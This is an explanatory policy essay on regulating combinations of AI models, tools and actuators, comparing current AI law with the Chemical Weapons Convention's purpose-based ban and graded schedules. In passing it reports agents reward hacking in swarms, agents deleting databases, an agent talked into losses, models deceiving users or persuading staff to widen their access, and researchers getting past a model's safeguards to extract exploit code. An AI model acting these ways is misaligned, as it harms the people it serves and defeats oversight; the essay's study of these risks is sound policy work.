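# Regulating combinations of AI models, tools and actuators instead of models alone

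## Models, tools and actuators, and where AI rules attach today

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) by combination means attaching legal duties to a trained AI program together with the software it can operate, some freedom to act without asking anyone first, and something that changes the world outside the computer, such as a weapon or a payment account. Most AI law instead applies to the trained program, the company that trains it, or the purpose for which a company sells it. The reason for regulating the combination is that the same program can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. However, a combination is harder to name, count and find than a product or a company.

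### One model in three set-ups

A *model* is the trained AI program itself. It turns inputs into outputs, often text, and on its own changes nothing outside the computer. Suppose a company offers its model as a chat program, and an office manager asks it which printer to buy. The model returns a recommendation, and the manager decides whether to follow it.

Now suppose the manager's employer connects the same model to a shopping site and a payment account. The model still only produces text, but ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, reads that text and passes any properly formed payment request to the bank's interface. The bank's reply becomes the model's next input, and the loop repeats until the printer is ordered. The bank's interface is a *tool*, meaning software that a model can call. Web browsers and programs that run code are other common tools. The account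 is an *actuator*, meaning whatever carries out a decision in the world. The employer has given the system an *affordance*, a resource for affecting the world, and will probably limit it with a *permission*, such as permission to spend up to $500 a day.

In the third set-up, an armed force installs the chat program's model file, unchanged, on a drone. The model takes in camera images and outputs commands that steer the drone or release a munition.

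*Autonomy*, how far a system acts without a person approving each consequential step, varies separately from all this. The employer can require the manager to approve every payment, or let the system spend freely up to the limit. The drone can wait for an operator to confirm each target or proceed without confirmation. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level zero, the system can do only what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates. They report that the field has no standard way to classify or measure the autonomy of AI agents. Without one, it would be harder to write a rule that limits autonomy.

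The word *agent* usually refers to set-ups like the second and third. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses it for systems that can independently take actions in pursuit of complex goals with only limited human oversight. An older definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A model without sensors and effectors does not meet this definition, so an agent in the textbook's sense is already a combination. The textbook definition would be far too broad for a statute, though, because it covers a thermostat and arguably also the chat program, if showing words to a reader counts as acting on the environment.

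In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude a small version of the payment set-up by putting it in charge of an office vending machine with real stock and money. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. During the first trial Claude also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The same model made both errors, but only the discounts lost money, because the engineers had given Claude control of the prices but no body with which to make deliveries.

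### Where rules attach now

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The paper lists seven places to intervene, each a party on whom a legislature can place a duty: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the companies that deploy applications, the platforms that support those applications, and end users. A rule's *trigger*, meaning what brings a case under it, is separate from who bears the duty. In the best-known AI laws, the trigger is a fact about a model, a developer or an intended use.

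The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that people build with them. The rules for models depend mainly on how much computation was used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and hence to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of the computation used. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which also lists the threshold as under review. Since August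 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A compute threshold is practical because the developer can calculate the figure from its own records, and nobody has to predict what customers will do. But the figure is the same whether the model is used in a chat program, a shopping system or a drone.

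The United States also applied rules to models themselves, but did so through export controls and much more abruptly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied national security export controls to both (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known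 American use of export control powers of this kind.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has a large commercial interest in the matter, but according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern to compare with that account. The Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

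The episode shows that a rule on models can work quickly. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and by late that night one company had removed the models from use worldwide. The rule was also imprecise, because people asking Fable about printers lost access along with anyone probing a bank's software. Officials had regulated the model, but Anthropic met the concern by changing the software around it, not the underlying model. It trained a better classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, which by Anthropic's figures stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

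To some observers, what followed the action against Anthropic looks like licensing. An executive order of June 2 had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models and called for a voluntary framework instead. But after the action, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and held the wider launch until it had official approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events, and Adam Conner, who wrote it, made the case again in Lawfare. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the administration had still not published the framework by October, leaving it unclear which models it covers. Developers cannot plan for the framework until they know what triggers it.

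State law has targeted developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to certain developers of large "frontier" models, roughly the most capable of their day. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these developers must disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" must also write, publish and implement a safety framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while the California bill was still before the legislature, describes both measures as limited to large frontier developers.

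Both acts make clear that the duty falls on frontier developers. But the employer who connects the model to a payment account and the armed force with the drone are not frontier developers, so they owe nothing under either act. California's legislators acknowledged a related gap in their findings, reprinted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

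The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on the purpose that the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Annex III* of the Act lists eight high-risk areas, including biometrics, education and the administration of justice. Safety components of certain regulated products also count as high-risk. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated this October.

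This trigger comes closer than the other existing ones to distinguishing the three set-ups, but it still misses most of the difference between them. Buying printers is not among the eight areas, so adding a payment account does not put the chat program on the list. The armed drone is not covered either, because the Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

### The combination as a trigger

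A rule on combinations would apply when the parts are joined. For example, a legislature could require registration of any system in which a model can send more than $10,000 a day from an account without a person approving each payment. The rule would not cover a chat program that can't send payments, however much computation went into training it. Nor would it cover an accountant who uses the same account by hand, or a model with access to the account if a person has to approve each payment. Removing that approval step would trigger the duty to register, even though no part is new and each was already lawful and unregulated.

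Someone still has to do the registering, and the candidates are the seven parties on Curl and Rozenshtein's map. The developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a bank account. The bank sees the payments but may not know that a model is making them. The business that connected the two knows both facts, but it may be a very small firm that no regulator has heard of.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around discrete models or systems to fail against risks that arise when people deploy agents in real-world settings, which is a reason to want a trigger of this sort. But they also fault the AI Act for presuming that one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. That criticism also applies to a rule on combinations, which depends on that boundary even more than the AI Act does. An agent with a browser may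 be able to sign up for a new service halfway through a task, and the combination would then no longer be the one its owner registered.

The practical question is whether legislators can define such a rule, officials can apply it to individual cases, and inspectors can check that people obey it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for regulating combinations. In force since 1997 with 193 member states, it bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and an organisation in The Hague inspects the chemical industry to verify compliance. Many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses, so the drafters could not just ban the ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes, but it is also a *precursor* of mustard gas, meaning a reactant used to make it. The drafters therefore combined a ban that depends on a chemical's intended purpose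 with graded lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Similarly, a model, a bank interface and a drone each have legitimate uses, and the worry is what someone could make by combining them.

The comparison has an obvious weakness because software costs nothing to copy. A tonne of thiodiglycol has to be made in a plant, shipped and recorded in somebody's accounts, and it is gone once a factory has used it. A model is a file, and a developer who publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, loses control of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Inspectors would gain nothing by counting copies of a published model. Some parts of a combination can't be copied this way. Somebody has to manufacture and ship a drone, and a bank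 has to agree to open an account. Actuators behave most like chemicals, so methods from the Convention probably have their best chance there, though small drones are cheap and a determined fraudster can find a bank account without much trouble.

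## How much of the danger lies in the combination

A rule on combinations is worth its extra complexity only if joining the parts adds a good deal of danger. If a capable model is about as dangerous in a chat window as it is with a payment account, legislators may as well regulate the model, which is easier to name and find than a combination.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a detailed case for working on a system's surroundings to reduce the risk of "loss of control", broadly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The paper separates intrinsic causes, meaning what the system can do and tends to do, from extrinsic ones. It recommends that policymakers start with the extrinsic causes: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

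The deployment context is the intended use together with the setting. An army might use a system to scan and transliterate old documents or to pick targets. Both uses are in a military setting, but only targeting is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to step in. They suggest starting a list of such contexts with critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would refuse a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

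A system can have an affordance without permission to use it, or the reverse. It may be able to open and read a social media site but not be authorized to post, or be authorized to post but have no way to reach the site. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues propose that the deployer ask whether the task needs it, work out every action it would make possible, and use permissions to limit those actions to the minimum. For example, the office system that buys printers needs some way to pay, but a card that works at one shop would do, and the system probably doesn't need to send email. The deployer should repeat this process at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

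They think a framework built on capabilities would be ideal, but they don't start there because researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system needs to cause loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or how much of each is too much. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Companies have set their own thresholds, but these are hard to compare. One of Anthropic's is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's is based on whether a model has substantially sped up AI progress. There is also no agreed way to add capabilities together when a system falls a little short on several. An employer doesn't need to settle these questions to take away a system's email access.

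The argument concerns what can be controlled. It does not establish that a system's surroundings contribute more to the danger than its capability does, and Stix and colleagues call their framework complementary. They also expect it to weaken over time. Every restriction makes a system less useful, so competition will push companies and governments to loosen the restrictions. A more advanced system might also persuade people to give it more access or find a way around the limits, so the framework is likely to work best on less advanced systems.

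### The same model in different surroundings

How well a model performs depends partly on how people run it. Models like OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, work through a question before answering, and they do better on many tasks when they have more time and computing power to think. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from this computing power and from scaffolding, as well as from the model itself. An official who tested a model with little time to think could therefore underestimate what a customer would get out of it. But a better answer to a mathematics problem does no harm in itself, and extra thinking time doesn't connect a model to anything new in the world. The effect of thinking time is therefore a stronger reason to test models in more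 than one set-up than to regulate actuators.

Anthropic's vending-machine agent is more relevant because it handled real stock and money. Its improvement between the two office trials is hard to interpret, since Anthropic changed the models and the oversight tools together and added another AI agent as "CEO". The shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, which lost money, is easier to compare with the office shop because Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as the same system in a new place. The obvious difference was the customers, who easily talked the agent into bad deals. A rule that listed models, tools and actuators would have treated the two shops as identical.

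Other agents can matter as much as customers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone would have passed as honest if tested individually, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

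Thinking time and customers change what a model does, and other agents may too, but none of these is an actuator. The evidence therefore supports regulating something wider than the model, but it doesn't single out the parts that a combination rule would name.

Agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because someone had given them tools that run code or modify databases. In a chat window, the same mistakes would only have produced bad suggestions. Stein, who recounts these incidents, attributes an agent's tendency to misbehave to the underlying model and says its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action.

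If that is right, the danger is more like the product of the model and what it is connected to than their sum. A brilliant model that can't affect anything does no damage, and neither does a bank account attached to a program that never makes a payment. Asking what share of the danger lies in the combination is then a bit like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Legislators can instead ask which of the two factors they are able to reduce, and what the drawbacks would be.

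### What agents can already do

Stein counted 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting models to tools. Stein sorted them by whether they let an agent perceive something, reason about it or act on it. Tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. The number of servers (packages of tools) that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some servers manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones.

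Most of this activity is ordinary software development and other IT work, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The medical tools tend to process images rather than authorize prescriptions. The download figures record installations, not what agents did afterward, and they leave out tools that companies keep private.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial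 trades in the sample were real or simulated.

Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% are compatible because people can usually undo actions such as editing a file. A law that applied to any tool capable of acting would cover a great many harmless coding assistants. A law that applied only to irreversible actions would exempt nearly all of them, but would still cover about 8,000 actions in Anthropic's sample. Both sets of figures stop in early 2026, and agents have become more capable since.

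A system's autonomy changes more easily than its tools do. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action. New users switch to automatic approval of everything in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and intervening, and that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and would bear some of that friction. Still, its figures pose a difficulty for any rule that depends on whether a human approves actions, because users can move a system in or out of the rule's scope by changing a setting, and experienced users do this routinely.

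### Harm by words, and the open browser

A model can cause some harm without an actuator, by producing text that a person acts on. For example, it can explain how to make a poison or persuade someone to hand over their savings. Stein accepts that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its users, although it can't act itself.

It seems better to accept that a rule on combinations doesn't cover dangerous advice and manipulation, and to treat them separately. The rule could cover them if the person counted as the actuator, but then every chat program with a reader would be a combination, and the rule would be no different from a rule on models. The drawback of leaving manipulation out is that a system can also use it to get an actuator. A system that can't spend money may be able to convince an employee to raise its limit, and Stix and colleagues tell deployers to plan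 for this.

The other objection is that the danger of a combination may still depend mostly on the model's capability. A model with a web browser can use many of the sites a person can use, so an owner who grants that one tool may have granted access to thousands of actuators. In Stein's data, tools for unrestricted environments, such as the web or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of these general tools were of tools that could act. Models also help to write tools. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of newly published servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. If an agent can write its own connection to a service, its owner no longer has to install one, and what the agent can reach depends mostly on how capable it is. Stein expects counting published tools to stop being useful once agents build the tools they need as they go.

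But an agent that reaches a bank's website can't get into an account unless someone supplies the password or the bank accepts a new customer, and the bank can insist on proof that a human is present. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a human to authenticate large transfers, legal registrations and similar steps. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend governing classes of action, such as business transactions, rather than specific tools, since many tools do the same job and one tool can do many. A rule on payments would then apply whether the agent uses the bank's interface or clicks through its website.

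How well this reply works depends on who controls access to the actuator. If a shop accepts anyone with a valid card number, the objection is largely correct, because a capable agent with a browser can buy anything the shop sells. Stein adds that it is hard to distinguish agents from human visitors on websites built for people. But if a bank or a laboratory checks who is asking and why, access remains a separate requirement that an agent can't meet through capability alone. This is even more true of a drone's release mechanism, which an armed force can keep off the open web.

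*What Should Governments Do?*, the companion website to a book, proposes a compromise in which the trigger for regulation combines capability with autonomy, scale of deployment, and access to infrastructure, financial systems or physical actuators. The proposal is modelled on the EU's Seveso III Directive, which imposes duties automatically when a site holds enough of a hazardous substance, whatever the operator's record. A compound trigger fits the idea that the danger is a product of several factors, but it is harder to measure than the quantity of a chemical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that autonomy has no standard measure, and a capability score brings back the disputes that Stix and colleagues were trying to avoid.

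### Regulating the use, the developer or the environment

The main alternatives to a combination rule would each handle the following cases differently.

| Case | Rule on models | Rule on developers | Rule on uses | Rule on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's model learns to deceive during training | Applies if the model crosses the threshold | Applies | Too early, since nobody is using the model | Applies only if the model already has an actuator |
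| A chat program gives dangerous advice | Applies if the model crosses the threshold | Applies if the developer is large | Reaches whoever acts on the advice | Does not apply |
| A small firm lets a small model spend money without approval | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if lawmakers have listed that use | Applies |

An article in *IEEE Spectrum* states one position in its title, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the answer, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. The firm argues that rules on development burden small companies without changing whether a fraudster is liable. According to a Hoover Institution paper, a country can govern how people use AI within its borders but can't decide by itself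 what capabilities exist, because dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are developing the technology.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the fullest reply. They argue that users generally can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and may be defrauded themselves. Legislators would also have to foresee the important uses of a technology that may create whole new kinds of activity. Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on models. Texas legislators seriously considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have required an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

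The hammer comparison also fits agents poorly. In the *Wall Street Journal* trial, the agent gave away a PlayStation without a human owner having to make that decision. A court could still hold the operator responsible afterwards, but a legislator might prefer a duty that applies before the money is lost. A combination rule imposes one, and it depends less on stated intentions. It still applies if a firm says its agent buys only office supplies but the agent's account can pay anyone.

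Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, broadly capable AI. Their example of how model thresholds fail is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Companies change more slowly than models, and a regulator overseeing the company can also look into stolen research secrets or sabotage by staff, which aren't properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills don't usually change after they ship.

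A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting itself into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long treated connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. On how to regulate those, they write, "we do not have any very good answer." Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same weakness, noting that smaller organisations can also develop or deploy highly capable agents.

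Much of the Carnegie argument would equally support rules for combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological data, the other much weaker but with some of that data. The serious risk comes from using them together. They think safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They favor regulating the developer because they expect frontier companies, or those they delegate to, to build and control the most widely used systems.

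That expectation is probably the crux, and the tool counts only partly support it. Registered companies published about 5% of the tools in Stein's data but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. These companies include Google, a frontier developer, but also the payment firms PayPal and Stripe. Control is fairly concentrated, but a good part of it belongs to businesses that a rule on frontier developers would not cover.

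Gardhouse and colleagues would focus on the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and rely on law that already governs them, including contract, tort and financial regulation. Independent firms often make the tools, and the EU's AI Act does not treat those firms as providers of models or systems. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that regulation should address the whole chain of risk in a use and strengthen structural constraints that can limit harm. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can test a model for what it will do with a tool that does not yet exist, so continuous evaluation in the real world should replace one-time certification.

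Regulating an agent's environment is difficult because it can include almost anything, and Gardhouse and colleagues leave the detailed work on existing law for later. Some of that law also assumes that the other party is human. A combination rule would apply the same idea more narrowly. It would add duties at the few connections where a mistake is hard to undo and somebody already controls access, such as large bank transfers and the release of a drone's munitions. It would not cover dangerous advice or deception learned in training, for which the developer remains the more sensible target.

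## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon and lists its precursors

A rule on combinations can regulate the finished combination, its parts, or both. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates both. Its ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose, as set out in Article II. An annex contains three graded lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, which determine only what states must declare and open to inspection. The ban and the schedules only partly overlap. Thiodiglycol is on a schedule, but an ink factory can legally use it. A cylinder of chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a town, even though no schedule lists chlorine.

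### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Convention, published by the treaty's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in making a toxic chemical. These definitions cover many ordinary goods, including the chlorine that disinfects drinking water.

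A ban on everything within them would shut down the chemical industry. Article II therefore exempts chemicals that someone intends for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
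- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

This test is known as the general-purpose criterion, though the treaty doesn't use that phrase. The OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* points out that the treaty doesn't define "chemical weapons purposes". Instead, it lists the permitted purposes and bans all others. The drafters therefore didn't have to predict how somebody might turn a chemical into a weapon, and the ban also covers chemicals that nobody had made when the negotiations ended.

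Intentions are hard to prove, but the condition about types and quantities helps, because an inspector can weigh what is in a laboratory's storeroom and compare it with the stated purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent can say that it tests gas masks, which is a protective purpose. The same explanation would fail for half a tonne, because nobody needs that much to test masks.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, police may use tear gas on a crowd in their own country, but an army that uses the same canister as a method of warfare breaks the treaty. The same rule applies to other riot control agents, and states must declare which of these agents they hold.

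### Weapons in pieces

Article II has a different test for hardware. Munitions and devices are chemical weapons if they were specifically designed to cause harm through toxic chemicals. So is any equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The fact sheet's examples include mortars, artillery shells, mines and spray tanks. The test is narrow because the drafters did not want to restrict conventional weapons. On this wording, an ordinary crop-spraying plane is not a chemical weapon even when loaded with nerve agent, because it wasn't designed for that use. The nerve agent is still a chemical weapon, so a state that planned the flight would be in breach.

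The convention defines these things as chemical weapons "together or separately". Without those words, a state could store a toxic chemical in one depot and empty chemical shells in another, and neither depot would contain a complete weapon. The state could then put the parts together shortly before an attack.

Binary weapons are the extreme case, because their ingredients mix only when the weapon is used. In the design the fact sheet describes, a munition holds a non-lethal chemical, and soldiers insert a second one shortly before firing. The munition then releases the toxic product at the target. The United States built a prototype binary bomb, the Big Eye. Until the ingredients mix, the arsenal may contain no toxic agent, so a ban on toxic agents alone would not cover the weapon.

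Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines the *key component* of a binary or multicomponent chemical system as the precursor that plays the most important role in determining how toxic the final product is, and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals in the system. It expressly includes key components among precursors. It also covers toxic chemicals whether they are produced in a factory, in a munition or elsewhere, so a government can't argue that it has made no toxic chemical because the last reaction takes place inside a shell.

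The general definition of a precursor probably already covers the ingredients of a binary weapon, since it applies to any reactant at any stage. The narrower term picks out the ingredient with the "most important role", but identifying that ingredient takes judgment and could be hard when a weapon has several. The schedules reduce this problem in practice by naming the main final-stage precursors in advance.

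Article II also covers the places where a weapon's parts are combined. A "chemical weapons production facility" includes any equipment that was designed, built or used since the start of 1946 to fill munitions with chemicals or to load the separate containers of a binary weapon into the munition. The definition also covers equipment for the last stage of making certain chemicals, but excludes some lower-risk plants, including those that could make less than a tonne. It also excludes plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of lawful work and makes up no more than 3% of the output, provided that the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

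### The three schedules

The schedules identify the chemicals subject to routine declaration and inspection. The annex expressly says that they don't define chemical weapons. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) sets out the criteria for adding a chemical, which concern how dangerous it is to the aims of the treaty and how much legitimate use it has.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, mustard gas and some precursors from the final stage of making a nerve agent. A chemical can also qualify if its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already on the schedule and it is likely to have similar properties. Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities.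 Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk, or have been weapons in the past, and that industry may make in bulk.

Commercial use can therefore count for more than a chemical's record in war. Both sides in the First World War used choking agents extensively, including phosgene. Phosgene is still on Schedule 3, the least restrictive, because it is also an important ingredient in commercial products. States must take the criteria into account, but the criteria are not a formula, so two governments can disagree about where a chemical belongs.

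Many entries cover a whole family of related chemicals, so a small change to a molecule doesn't necessarily take it off the list. States had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. Some families would have included products with ordinary uses, so the drafters exempted those by name. The OPCW's scientific advisers warn against relying only on registry numbers, the catalogue numbers chemists use to identify substances. Two versions of the same chemical can have different numbers, or one can have none, and the advisers recommend treating every version as covered.

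### Thresholds by weight

The quantities are in the treaty's verification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces online. Schedule 1 chemicals are under something close to a licensing system. Under FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, a state may have no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The restriction on purposes rules out most industrial uses that Article II would permit. The state must produce them at one small facility it has approved, with exceptions for limited amounts elsewhere. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything.

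For the other two schedules, 2 and 3, the duties begin when the amount of a chemical reaches a set weight. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* covers Schedule 2, and FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* covers Schedule 3. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. One chemical in part A, the incapacitating agent BZ, has an asterisk because much lower thresholds apply to it.

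| Category | Example | Declaration | Inspection | Mixtures exempt from declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Approved facilities; small research and medical laboratories exempt | All declared facilities | None |
| Schedule 2A, with asterisk | BZ | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg | 1% or less; up to 10% if the yearly amount is under 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | Amiton | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne | 1% or less; up to 10% if the yearly amount is under 1 tonne |
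| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 30% or less |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most industrial organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | None |

All weights are per calendar year. A user whose amount falls between the two columns has to file a declaration but doesn't have to receive inspectors. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold.

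The thresholds also count different activities. A site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produces, processes or consumes more than the threshold, so the rule applies to an ink maker that buys thiodiglycol as well as to the company that makes it. For Schedule 3, only production counts. This greatly reduces paperwork, but a factory that buys phosgene doesn't have to make a site declaration, however much it uses.

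When thresholds apply to individual sites, people can avoid them by dividing an activity among several sites. States must also report national totals for each scheduled chemical, with imports and exports by country. An official could in principle compare these totals with the sites' declarations, though a difference wouldn't show which site was responsible.

### How diluted is diluted enough?

Many products contain a little of a scheduled chemical, and declaring all of them would be pointless. The treaty's verification annex generally exempts low concentrations from declaration, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical create a risk. The annex doesn't define "low" as a percentage, and leaves that to later guidelines that the member states must approve.

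States took three years from the treaty's entry into force to agree on declaration limits for mixtures containing Schedule 3 chemicals or the precursors in Schedule 2. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempt mixtures that contain 30% or less of these chemicals. In 2008, a review conference "noted with concern" that the limit for the more dangerous Schedule 2A chemicals was still unresolved. States agreed on one in December 2009, more than twelve years after entry into force.

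The compromise in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) is based on both the chemical's concentration and its weight. Suppose a site processes 500 kilograms a year of a Schedule 2A chemical other than BZ. That amount is above the declaration threshold but below the inspection threshold. If the chemical makes up 20% of a mixture, the site must declare it. At 5% the site is exempt, though it would have to declare two tonnes a year. At 1% or less it is exempt whatever the amount.

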